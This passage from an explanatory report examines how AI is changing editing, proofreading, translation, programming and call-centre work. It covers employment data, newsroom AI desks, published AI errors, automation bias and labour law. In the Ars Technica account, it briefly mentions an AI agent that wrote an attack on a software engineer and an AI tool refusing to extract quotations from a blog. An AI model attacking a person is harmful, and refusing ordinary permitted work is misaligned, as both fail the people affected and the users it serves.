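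If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, the loss on Meng and Chen's scale would be about 0.36 per unit of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab, an economic policy centre at Yale, using the monthly household survey behind the American unemployment rate. The data were consistent with a loss of up to 0.39. A similar comparison by Chandar was consistent with a loss of up to 0.45, where turning all the saved time into job cuts would mean a loss of 0.35. Neither comparison can rule out that employers did this. These upper limits depend on assumptions, especially that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's exposure score, and Meng and Chen chose some of their settings after seeing the results.

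They also compared job growth from May 2022 to May 2025 across 686 occupations, using the Bureau's employer survey. When an occupation's observed AI use was higher by one standard deviation, or 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, its employment grew about 0.7% less. The standard error was 0.76%, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The largest loss that still fits the data is

(0.0069 + 1.96 × 0.0076) / 0.18 ≈ 0.12

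for an occupation that scores 1, compared with one that scores 0. An occupation that scores 0.5 could have lost about 6% of its jobs to AI in three years without contradicting this result. For editors, that would be more than 5,000 jobs. McClatchy's 90 or so layoffs would be far too few to notice.

Meng and Chen did find a clear negative link between AI use and job growth when they did not adjust for broad occupational groups. But the same occupations had already shown a weaker negative link between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT.

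Proofreading is harder still, because there are so few proofreaders. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change between two counts, at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be about 2.8 times its standard error:

2.8 × √2 × 0.046 ≈ 0.18.

On this logarithmic scale, 0.18 means a loss of about 17%. That is more than 900 of the 5,490 salaried proofreaders employed in 2023, and the loss would have to come on top of the existing decline.

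The employment figures are too imprecise to show whether AI is displacing proofreaders. Had proofreading jobs kept shrinking at their 2011–2023 rate, about 4,870 would have remained in May 2025. The survey found 4,580, which is 6% fewer, but with sampling error the true number could be anywhere from 17% below the trend to 7% above it. AI may therefore have removed no proofreading jobs within two years, or as many as one in six.

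Meng and Chen recommend measuring how many hours people in each occupation work with AI, alongside the number of jobs. This would be difficult for proofreaders, who hold roughly one in 14,000 American jobs. A random survey of 10,000 workers would probably include at most one. Payroll records from many employers or figures from publishers would be more useful, but few publishers release them.

The official counts also come out about a year after the date they cover. The Bureau published its May 2025 figures on 15 May 2026, eleven days after Infopro Digital announced its plan. If it keeps to that schedule, the first American figures for a date after McClatchy introduced its content scaling agent will come out in spring 2027. The September layoffs can't appear until the May 2027 count, which is due in 2028.

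## What work and responsibility fall to the staff who remain?

Employment figures also don't show how work changes for the people who keep their jobs. When a publisher gives writing or copy editing to an AI system, the remaining reporters and editors have to check its output and usually take the blame for mistakes that get through. The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, Ohio, is among the first mainstream newspapers to divide the work this way systematically, and its editor says reporters have gained a day a week.

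### Cleveland's AI rewrite desk

Newspapers used to employ "rewrite men", who took calls from reporters and turned their notes into articles. Chris Quinn, who edits The Plain Dealer and its website Cleveland.com, has revived the job with a chatbot. He advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and filled the post in January 2026 with Joshua Newman, a journalist from a Texas news site, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

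In a Washington Post article, *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*, Oremus and Nover (2026) describe the procedure. The reporter types up notes and quotations and sends them to Newman. He prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into a full draft, reviews it, and returns it to the reporter, who reads it once more before publication. The desk mostly handles short, simple stories from three suburban counties, where Newman's paper closed most of its bureaus more than a decade ago. Quinn expects the reporters there to file four stories a day.

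Quinn wrote in a 14 February column that taking writing out of reporters' workloads had freed a workday a week for each of them (quoted in Kennedy, 2026, *An AI-boosting editor blasts j-schools as being out of touch*). Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters produced as many stories a week as before and spent the extra day in the field.

A reporter who files four stories a day files 20 a week, so saving eight hours a week means saving 24 minutes per story, which is plausible for a short article. But part of the work has moved to Newman. If he works 40 hours a week, the newsroom gains time overall only if more than five reporters each save eight hours a week, and neither article gives the number who use the desk. The claim also comes from the people who run the desk.

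### More reporting

The best evidence for Quinn's side is the reporting that Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, did with the extra time. An AI tool that scans transcripts of school board meetings alerted her to an overcrowded high school. She broke the story, then wrote a longer feature about how rapid growth was changing a small farming community. Atassi says the rewrite desk also gave Drown time to sit at kitchen tables with residents who feared losing farmland to a state plan for industry. Drown told Oremus and Nover that she still outlines her stories and decides what the news is.

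Quinn also argues that AI helps the paper keep its staff, which has shrunk from about 400 in the late 1990s to 71. He said a tool that turns the reporters' podcasts into articles brought in more than 10 million page views in 2025, although page views do not measure how much money the articles earned.

Other local papers use AI to find stories that nobody would otherwise have covered. The Midcoast Villager in Maine gives its reporters AI summaries of government meetings in 43 towns, and they choose which ones to follow up, according to Kennedy, a journalism professor at Northeastern University. Pachal argues in *The impact of AI on local journalism* that AI can cut the work of covering a long school board meeting from hours to minutes. But he thinks it more likely that the paper no longer employs the reporter who might have gained those hours, and that an editor or sole proprietor will publish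 as many pieces as possible. Whether AI leads to more reporting therefore depends on whether the publisher is willing to keep paying reporters.

### The critics in the newsroom

Four other current and former Plain Dealer journalists told Oremus and Nover that the growing reliance on AI had hurt quality and morale. One said that AI-generated stories went out with few safeguards, despite the paper's claims of thorough editing. Another said they had tried to use the tools, but their annual review still faulted them for using AI too little. The journalists spoke anonymously because they feared retribution, which makes their accounts hard to check. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft. He told CJR that he did not aim to cut jobs or raise output.

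Atassi acknowledged that the model makes things up and that it gets quotations wrong most often. In February she said that no such error had reached publication, but the desk had been running for only about six weeks by then.

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI mistakes kept by the British trade publication Press Gazette, describes a different kind of failure in September. Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter, found her byline on a Cleveland.com story that she had neither written nor reviewed, and that had appeared while she was on her honeymoon. The site removed her name, said it had added the byline in error, and credited its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools. It has not explained who gave the story its final reading.

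### Why checking takes so long

Reviewers who know a subject well can still miss an AI system's mistakes. In April 2026 The Sacramento Bee used McClatchy's content scaling agent to make a new version of a story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. Reporters who worked on the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). McClatchy's Greg Farmer said that the reviewers had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made one of the statements.

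Reporters at the Bee now have to look for mistakes they would not have made themselves. These are hard to find because a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. In a reporter's copy, a muddled sentence often marks something the reporter did not quite understand, and an experienced copy editor learns to stop there.

Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes using AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language of his book about AI and truth. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing, with more than 4,000 tracked changes, but still contained 26 faulty quotations, which The New York Times exposed days after the book's publication in May 2026. Rosenbaum writes that the editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and false reference numbers, while some that "read cleanly" survived. He has a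 reputation to defend, but his account is consistent with how language models fail.

Checking also takes just as long when the draft is better. A 600-word article might contain 30 names, figures, dates and quoted phrases. If finding each one in the notes takes 20 seconds, the check takes ten minutes, whoever wrote the draft. A reporter who writes the article herself does much of this checking as she types.

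AI saves even less time in copy editing. In GDPval, checking a model's work took professionals about a quarter of the time they needed to do the work themselves, but they were mostly checking new documents. A copy editor starts with a finished story, and reading it closely is already most of the job. To check that an AI edit hasn't changed the meaning, the editor has to read the original and the edited version side by side.

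One AI-assisted reporter produces most of the articles on the business site Quartz, publishing more than 50 a day, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026). In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per article to choose the subject, produce the text and check it.

### Automation bias

People also tend to rely too much on a machine that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can cause errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. An editor whose tool highlights four doubtful claims may check only those and miss a fifth that is false. It can also cause errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice. An editor may, for example, accept a "correction" to an unusual surname that the reporter had spelled properly.

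A more accurate system can make the bias worse. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in five of every 100 stories and the checker catches four of them, so one faulty story gets through. A better model makes such mistakes in only two stories, but the checker, who now rarely finds any, reads faster and catches one of the two, so one faulty story still gets through.

Experiments from 2026 have measured some of the conditions that produce the bias. Laban and colleagues found rare, severe and unmarked errors, which are the hardest kind for a reviewer to spot, and people who edit AI drafts keep much of the text they are given. Researchers could test for the bias directly in newsrooms by planting the same errors in two sets of stories, telling editors that an AI had edited one set and a colleague the other, and counting the errors they caught in each.

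Publishers can reduce the risk somewhat. Pachal recommends training editors to recognise mistakes typical of AI and using tools that draw their answers from documents the user supplies. Such tools make invented facts less likely, but the Bee's content scaling agent mixed up the witnesses even though it was working from a published story.

### Where the copy desk's tasks go

Quinn's suggestion that AI could take over transcribing, proofreading and copy editing worried one of his staff, who told Oremus and Nover, "That ‘busy work’ used to be someone else’s job." When a publisher abolishes a copy desk, software may do the first pass, but the checking usually moves to the reporter or the section editor, who must add it to their existing work unless the publisher takes something else away. In France, the Créteil court suspended Infopro Digital's cuts partly because the company had not worked out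 how much of this extra work there would be.

The last person to read a story also changes. On a copy desk, that was someone who had not worked on it, but in Cleveland the reporter reads the AI-assisted stories last. Reporters have the notes, so they can catch an altered quotation that an outsider would accept. But they also know what the story is supposed to mean, and may read that meaning into a sentence that means something else. The reporters at the Bee may have made this mistake. In Cleveland, Newman also checks the draft, but he prompted it.

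Some published articles look as if nobody read the final version closely. In May 2026 The Telegraph ran a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that had a chatbot's offer of two more subheadings about halfway down. In July Bristol Live left a chatbot's reply at the end of a Facebook post. Tobitt lists both cases. A proofreader would have seen either mistake within seconds. The Telegraph declined to comment, so it is unclear who, if anyone, had read its story in full. A label saying that staff reviewed an article can also be misleading. The Baltimore Sun described two AI-generated analyses as reviewed by staff, but one of them twice called Trump the "former president", as Kennedy recounts.

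Editors who commission articles now also have to check that the writer exists. The magazine Science published a piece by somebody impersonating the British freelance journalist Caroline Williams, apparently with AI's help, and found out only three months later. Its editors had dealt with the impostor only by email and did not notice the fraud while editing the piece. Williams, who saw the original draft, called it clunky and said several rounds of editing had made it publishable. The Ottawa Citizen now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photo. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of one columnist only when the name on the invoice did not match.

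Checking identities is what economists call a new task for people. It creates work for editors but only restores the protection readers used to have. It also makes life harder for honest beginners whom the editor has never met.

### Who answers for a published error?

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a 64-page summer guide that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The paper had licensed the guide from King Features, owned by the magazine publisher Hearst, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran it too. Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who wrote the list, admitted he had used AI and not double-checked the results. Fortune (2025) reported that King Features fired him.

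Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, had reviewed the guide. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes a vice president saying that the company had historically not reviewed the inserts it bought. Melissa Bell, the chief executive, published an apology on 29 May. Telander's *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism* quotes her admission that she was asked about the inserts when she took the job in September 2024, and quickly approved them to avoid losing revenue.

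The Sun-Times was already publishing its inserts without checking them before AI was involved. AI made this more dangerous, because a careless freelancer without a chatbot might get an author or a plot wrong but would be unlikely to invent ten books. Buscaglia, who made the mistake, lost his work over it, while the managers who had accepted the section without reading it apologised.

Ars Technica, a technology site owned by Condé Nast, dealt with invented quotations more severely. On 13 February 2026 it published a story by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, about an AI agent that had written an attack on the software engineer Scott Shambaugh. Edwards, who was ill, had tried to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an AI tool. When the tool refused, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words ended up in his notes. He used the paraphrase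 as quotations in the article without checking the blog. The site withdrew the story two days later and then fired him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the fabrication a serious failure of the site's standards and said that it broke a written policy. The site has since forbidden staff to use AI to extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source, so reporters must do that work themselves again. A program that compares each quotation in a draft with the reporter's notes would take less work and would catch most of the altered quotations in Cleveland. It would have missed the fabricated quotations at Ars Technica, because the wrong words were already in the notes.

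At The New York Times, an AI tool turned a summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, into a quotation, which the paper's Canada bureau chief used in an article on 14 April 2026 (Pixel Envy, *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*). The correction on 1 May said that the reporter should have checked the tool's output, but did not mention the editors who had handled the article. Nobody can know whether the copy desk, which the paper closed in 2017, would have checked the quotation.

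Senior editors also make mistakes when they rely on AI. Peter Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run Mediahuis Ireland before becoming a fellow at Mediahuis, which owns NRC. In March 2026 an NRC investigation found quotations that it could not verify in 15 of his 53 blog posts. He admitted that he had trusted AI summaries of reports and had noticed fake quotations in two posts months earlier without correcting them. One of the summarised reports came from the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) and the Tow Center, a research centre. CJR describes fake quotations as a growing problem for journalists and academics.

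| Publication | Error | Consequence for the writer | What the publisher did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Sun-Times, May 2025 | Ten invented books | Fired by King Features | Chief executive apologised |
| Ars Technica, February 2026 | Invented quotations | Fired | Withdrew the story, tightened its rules |
| Mediahuis, March 2026 | Unverifiable quotations in 15 blog posts | Suspended as a fellow | Its own newspaper exposed him |
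| The New York Times, April 2026 | AI summary printed as a quotation | Blamed in the correction | Corrected it after 17 days |
| Sacramento Bee, April 2026 | Witnesses' accounts mixed up | None reported | Removed the line without a correction |
| Berlingske (Denmark), May 2026 | Invented experts and quotations | Suspended | Removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations |

Most of the penalties fell on the person who had used the tool, which is fair where that person broke a clear rule, as at Ars Technica and Berlingske. It is less fair where the publisher chose the tool, required its use or set a quota that left no time for checking. The reporters at the Bee were reviewing text produced by company software. If McClatchy had held them responsible for the mistake, it would have penalized them for an error they neither made nor chose to risk.

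These cases come from a list of scandals, so they don't show how often AI text is wrong, or whether it is wrong more often than human work. Several involve reporters experimenting with chatbots on their own, which is different from a publisher giving a whole task to an agent.

*Recursive press freedom as the capacity to control and learn from mistakes*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more broadly that a free press has to be able to find and publish its own mistakes, and that generative AI threatens this because so much about its use in journalism is unknown. Berlingske was able to trace its error to a tool that was meant to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article, but never received the article and made up the results. The Bee changed its sentence without telling readers, so they could not learn from the mistake.

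### Whose name goes on the article?

In Cleveland, a story from the rewrite desk carries only the reporter's byline unless the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release. Quinn compared AI to Microsoft Excel, which the paper also used without disclosing it. The comparison is weak because a spreadsheet gives the same total each time, while a language model may alter a quotation. A reporter with a sole byline is publicly responsible for sentences that a model wrote and another person edited.

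Journalists can refuse to have their names on stories. In October 2026 unionised staff at two Ohio newspapers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, demanded that USA Today Co. take their bylines off stories that featured a new AI chatbot, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). Removing a byline protects the journalist's reputation, but it does not stop the company from publishing the story.

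The opposite problem arises when a byline names no real person. Brown Brothers Media, which owns sites such as Space Daily, admitted that until May 2026 it had used invented contributors with false credentials. An investigation by the technology site Futurism, summarised by Tobitt, found that the company had laid off dozens of writers and effectively replaced them with AI. Some articles, including personal essays, later appeared under team bylines. Readers can still complain to the company, but no individual has vouched for the text.

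### Pay and new roles

Public accounts of the Cleveland desk don't include salaries, so it is unclear whether checking AI drafts pays more or less than writing or copy editing did. Quinn has suggested giving the rewrite job to reporters straight out of college, so he seems to regard it as entry-level work with entry-level pay, although careful review takes as much skill as editing.

AI skills may also become a requirement for getting hired rather than a reason for higher pay. In The Objective's *It’s healthy for student journalists to raise concerns about AI* (2026), an early-career journalist writes that most adverts for reporting jobs asked for knowledge of AI tools. This is one applicant's impression, but it fits McClatchy's decision to add AI to its job descriptions and performance reviews.

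There are few new roles so far. The Plain Dealer created one rewrite post, and Infopro Digital planned five edition-head positions. Reporters who save a day by using AI are not necessarily paid more, because the employer fills the day with more reporting.

### How do beginners learn to edit?

A good reviewer needs skills that people learn mostly by doing the work. Junior copy editors learn to notice the difference between "may pay up to £2 million" and "will pay £2 million" by editing hundreds of ordinary stories and having a senior colleague correct their edits. If AI takes over the ordinary stories, beginners miss this practice, and the publisher eventually runs out of people who can check the AI.

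One Plain Dealer journalist feared that the AI tools would deprive younger colleagues of on-the-job training. A recent graduate prompted Quinn's column by withdrawing from a reporting fellowship there because it involved no writing. Quinn blamed journalism schools for teaching students to reject AI. He advised would-be journalists to skip a journalism degree and study political science, technology and how government and business work.

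His critics reply that writing is part of reporting. Kennedy says that he makes sense of his reporting by writing it up. brokenbottleboy, in *AI;DR*, a media newsletter, adds that a model's draft determines a story's shape and vocabulary even if people check every fact. A reporter who writes up the council's building contract may realise as she writes that she never asked who else had bid. If she only hands over notes, the model's smooth draft can hide the gap. Drown's habit of outlining each story first keeps some of this thinking, and Quinn says that people still write the more complex stories.

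Quinn thinks graduates could learn what makes a good story by working on the rewrite desk. This is plausible, since they would handle notes and drafts from many reporters in a short time. But Nick Diakopoulos, a professor at Northwestern University, told Oremus and Nover that AI tools struggle to judge which sources are credible, what matters to a community and what a story's main point should be. A beginner may not notice these failures, so an experienced editor would have to check the beginner's decisions, which would use up some of the time the desk is supposed to save.

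Kennedy and his colleagues at Northeastern generally forbid students to let AI do the writing, although the university gives everyone access to Claude. A teacher writing for Poynter (2026) instead had students judge an outline made by AI. They had to say whether it left out anything important or got the emphasis wrong, and whether they could have organised the story better themselves. The exercise trains students to review, but they can answer the last question only if they know how to organise a story.

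These arguments rest on experience in classrooms and newsrooms, not on measurements of how people's editing changes once they stop doing it by hand. A publisher could guard against the risk by having trainees edit some stories before they see the AI's version, then go over both versions with a senior editor. Five stories a day at 20 minutes each would take the trainee an hour and 40 minutes, plus the senior editor's time. The publisher would pay for that time, and a competitor that had trained nobody could then hire the trainee away.

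## What do translation and other knowledge jobs show?

Machines began doing translators' work years before they could do editors' work. Google released a Translate phone app in 2010. In 2017 it first used the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, for machine translation, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023). Translation also resembles copy editing, because translators rework someone else's text and must keep its meaning. Programmers and call-centre staff have worked with AI for less time, but their experience shows how the outcome can differ.

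### Translators become post-editors

In post-editing, an agency machine-translates a text and sends the draft and the original to a freelance translator to correct. Some customers want only errors of meaning removed, and others want a text as good as a human translation. The share of translation businesses using machine translation rose from just over 30% in 2023 to more than 50% in 2025, according to survey figures in *The status of post-editing in the language industry*.

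Agencies pay less for post-editing because they expect it to go faster. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told a journalist that one big agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video (Financial Times, *How AI has de-skilled translation*, 2026). Another translator said that agencies in her field, which includes legal and financial texts, had cut rates per word by about half. The company GTS Translation surveyed freelancers in 2025 and found smaller discounts. Many translators resisted giving any, and those who did mostly gave 10% to 30%.

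A lower rate reduces hourly pay unless checking a draft is proportionally faster than translating. At $1.50 instead of $5, Čermoch earns as much per hour as before only if checking takes no more than 30% of the time translating took. Professionals in GDPval needed about a quarter as long to check a model's work as to do the task themselves, so an agency could call even this rate fair. But a careful post-editor has to read the original and the draft together, which Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, calls "two or three times harder than pure translation work" in the Financial Times article. Even if checking takes three-quarters as long as translating did, a translator on half the old rate has to work 50% more hours to earn the same income.

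Čermoch says the work has also become duller because the machine does the creative part. Many experienced translators told the journalist that they refuse post-editing, and less skilled people are taking their place.

### Fewer jobs, and lower pay

The number of salaried translators and interpreters in the United States grew steeply until about 2010, then very slowly, and has fallen markedly in the past five years. Their share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak, according to the Financial Times, and their typical pay is now below the average for the whole economy. Freelancers have probably lost more. New translation projects on the major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the fall was due to AI.

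Llanos-Paredes and Frey, economic historians at Oxford, studied the slowdown after 2010 by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States. Translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Causation could run the other way, since people may turn to Google Translate where translators are scarce. But the result held up when the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the use of Google Translate but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way.

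Frey estimates the effect at about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than one would otherwise expect. A count of layoffs would miss these jobs because employers never created them.

Translators' pay has fallen and less skilled people have entered the work, as Autor and Thompson's theory predicts when a machine takes over hard tasks. But employment has fallen, while the theory predicts that it will rise. The theory also assumes that customers will spend more in total as the work gets cheaper, and they don't seem to have done so. Frey reports that the American translation industry grew 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over those years, so unless his figures already allow for inflation, the industry shrank in real terms. People read far more translated text than they used to, but machines produce much of it without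 a translator.

Growth in the number of translators stalled about ten years before the number clearly fell. The lack of a clear AI effect in employment figures for editors up to 2025 is therefore weak reassurance, especially since AI is improving much faster than it did in 2010.

### What translators say about the change

For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026), Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association for translators in late 2025. Many reported losing work, and respondents generally agreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. Of the 197 people who answered a question about their plans, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, and another 17.8% were undecided. Yet 44% of respondents had mixed feelings about AI, and more than a quarter felt positive.

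Only 175 of the association's roughly 2,750 members completed the survey, and nearly half of those who reported their experience had worked for more than 20 years. The survey could understate the losses because translators who have already left the profession may no longer belong to the association. It could also overstate them if people worried about AI were more likely to answer.

Post-editing has not replaced ordinary translation everywhere. In a British survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite, it made up 23.5% of translators' work on average, but nearly a fifth of respondents spent more than half their working time on it. The more post-editing people did, the less fair they found their pay and the worse the job suited them.

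Beginners in translation are losing the work they learn from, as some journalists in Cleveland feared would happen to their younger colleagues. AI increasingly translates the simple, general texts that trainees used to practise on. Of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise a student, 23 were less willing than before or no longer willing at all, and seven were more willing.

### Where human translators kept their place

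Human translators have fared best where mistakes are expensive. Chemjobber (2023), a blog, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee as saying that clients in law and medicine would pay extra for a human translation because an error could cost them a lot. For other work, many chose a machine draft checked by a human, which was about 40% cheaper.

Three years later, *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), made a similar point, naming legal, creative, public-service and diplomatic work as the areas where human judgment remains essential. The institute represents linguists and has a reason to stress their value, but it also conceded that one of its long-standing public arguments, that AI does badly in non-European languages, is probably no longer true for a growing number of them.

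Doing creative work may not protect translators. Subtitling is creative, and Čermoch's rate still fell by 70%. A legal duty to translate doesn't necessarily protect them either. Canada's government has to publish in English and French, but its Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030. Bowker and Rodrigues do not say how much of the cut is due to AI.

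Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, from a trade publication, reports that failures of AI-only translation often led some customers to return to human translators. It also reports that 90% to 98% of respondents who used machine translation or language models did some post-editing. By June 2026, however, people were telling the Financial Times that more companies had begun to skip human review because they were satisfied with the machine translation. Surveys of the translation business are likely to miss customers who no longer hire anyone.

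### Programmers: more code, fewer human readers

AI seems to have taken over the more tedious part of experienced programmers' jobs. They type less code and spend more time deciding what to build, according to the Financial Times.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Measured by pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, the average active developer's output rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the changes also got larger. The researchers could attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time, so they could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

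The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but reversals are a crude measure of quality because they miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

Human review did not keep up with the company's output. The company now makes 3.1 times as many changes as it did before the target, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 changes the company made before the target, 11 had no human review. It now makes 310, and about 99 have none. AI reviewers did some of the checking instead, covering about 84% of changes. People also commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%, and simply approved most of the others they reviewed.

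AI tools have increased coding much more than they have increased finished software. *AI boosts worker productivity* (Eastwood, 2026) summarises a study of more than 100,000 developers by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The 180% includes unsupervised agents, which cannot release software directly. Without them, coding activity still rose by 140%. The researchers attribute the gap to steps that people still do, such as reviewing and testing. App stores gained many new apps, but downloads did not rise to match, much as McClatchy's visits fell while its AI tool added articles.

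Neither study counts jobs, so both leave open whether companies will need fewer programmers.

### Call centres: fewer jobs, and where people went

Call centres employ far more people than publishing, so small changes in employment are easier to see. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. Before that, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since at least 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing.

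This pattern is consistent with AI being the cause, but does not prove it. The industry is still adding jobs in the Philippines, one of its main locations. Contact centres and related services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). According to the article, AI's effect can't be isolated from such a total, since hiring might have been stronger without AI.

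Revelio Labs also traced where workers in middle-income countries went. Only 10.8% of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product) or software and data jobs, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a forum post based on an American survey, also found that about half went into sales and miscellaneous office work. Many of those jobs are also exposed to AI.

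Employers can shrink a call centre without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer replacements for people who leave. American centres lose 30% to 45% of their staff every year, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further and replaced a 700-person customer service department with chatbots and other AI in 2023. It saved money, but customer satisfaction fell and it later rehired a handful of people, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported.

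### Which of these jobs does editing resemble?

Three features explain much of the difference between these jobs, and copy editing shares some of them with each.

| Job | Checking the output | Cost of an error | When the work gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Slow, and needs both languages | High in law and medicine, low for much else | More translated text, but fewer translators |
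| Programming | Partly automatic, by running the code | Often low, because changes can be reversed | More code and apps, but no matching rise in downloads |
| Call centres | Customers notice many failures | Usually small | About as many calls as before |
| Copy editing | Slow, with two versions to compare | High for libel, low for many slips | Little more to edit at a newspaper, perhaps more for freelancers |

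Copy editing is closest to translation in that a person has to check the work by reading both versions, whereas a programmer can test a program by running it. Copy editors are worse off than translators in one way, though, because a publisher can read an AI-edited story, find that it reads well, and conclude that nobody needs to check it. A company that orders a Japanese manual usually knows that it can't judge the result, which is a reason to pay a professional.

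Editing tasks differ in how much harm an error can do, much as translation tasks do. Investigative stories and medical books resemble the legal and medical texts that kept human translators in work, while event listings are closer to the general texts that did not. But a client who orders a translated contract would bear the losses from a mistake in it, and so has a reason to pay for careful work, whereas a newspaper has that reason mainly when a mistake could be libelous.

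Demand for editing at a newspaper works more like demand at a call centre. "There really is a lump of calls to answer," as *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* puts it, and cheaper answers don't give customers more problems. A newspaper likewise has a certain number of stories to edit. As the earlier staffing example showed, cheaper editing lowers the cost of an article too little to lead to many more articles.

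Freelance editors may benefit if AI gives clients more text that needs correcting, but translators found that correcting a machine's draft paid less than writing their own. Some translators may now compete with editors for work, since the CIOL presentation lists general writing and editing among the growing roles for linguists.

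## Can labour law and union contracts limit replacement?

Freelance translators had little say when agencies cut their rates for post-editing, but salaried editors can have more through labour law in France and union contracts in the United States. A French publisher that wants to replace editors with AI has to consult its staff, help the people it dismisses and assess the extra workload for those who remain, but it may then go ahead. Some American contracts ban replacement by AI outright, but they cover few newsrooms and don't protect jobs that a publisher cuts for other reasons.

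### What French publishers have to do first

Under the French Labour Code, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), before it introduces new technology. The council has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, whose fee the employer mostly pays. If the council gives no opinion in that time, its opinion is treated as negative. The employer must wait for the opinion but does not have to follow it. In 2025, for example, a court made Infopro Digital switch off some of its tools, and the company restored them once its councils had given unfavourable opinions.

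An employer that dismisses people for economic reasons must name a ground that the Code recognises, such as technological change. It must first try to retrain them or find them another post in the group. If it wants to dismiss ten or more people within 30 days, it must also draw up a job protection plan (*plan de sauvegarde de l'emploi*) and get the regional labour authority's approval. That threshold would explain why Groupe Moniteur, with 11 of Infopro Digital's threatened posts, was waiting for official approval in September while Gisi, with eight, apparently was not.

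The authority examines the procedure and the help on offer, not the employer's reason. An editor who believes that the software can't do the job has to go to a labour court after the dismissal. If the judges agree, they can award up to 20 months' pay, depending on length of service, but they can't force the employer to take the editor back on that ground alone.

The duty to protect employees' health can stop a plan earlier. Employers must assess and prevent risks such as overwork. In 2008 France's highest civil court upheld an order that stopped the engine maker Snecma from reorganising a site in a way that endangered its staff. The Créteil court relied on the health of the remaining staff when it suspended Gisi's eight dismissals. But an employer can meet this duty by measuring the workload and keeping enough people to handle it. Infopro Digital's plan would have been much harder to challenge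 with ten or eleven edition heads instead of five, and it would still have removed eight or nine copy editors.

### Clauses in American contracts

An American employer can replace non-union staff with software without consulting anyone. If the staff have a union, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, and the contract can limit the use of AI. Only 11.2% of American workers had union representation in 2025, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The NewsGuild, a media union with about 27,000 members, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions.

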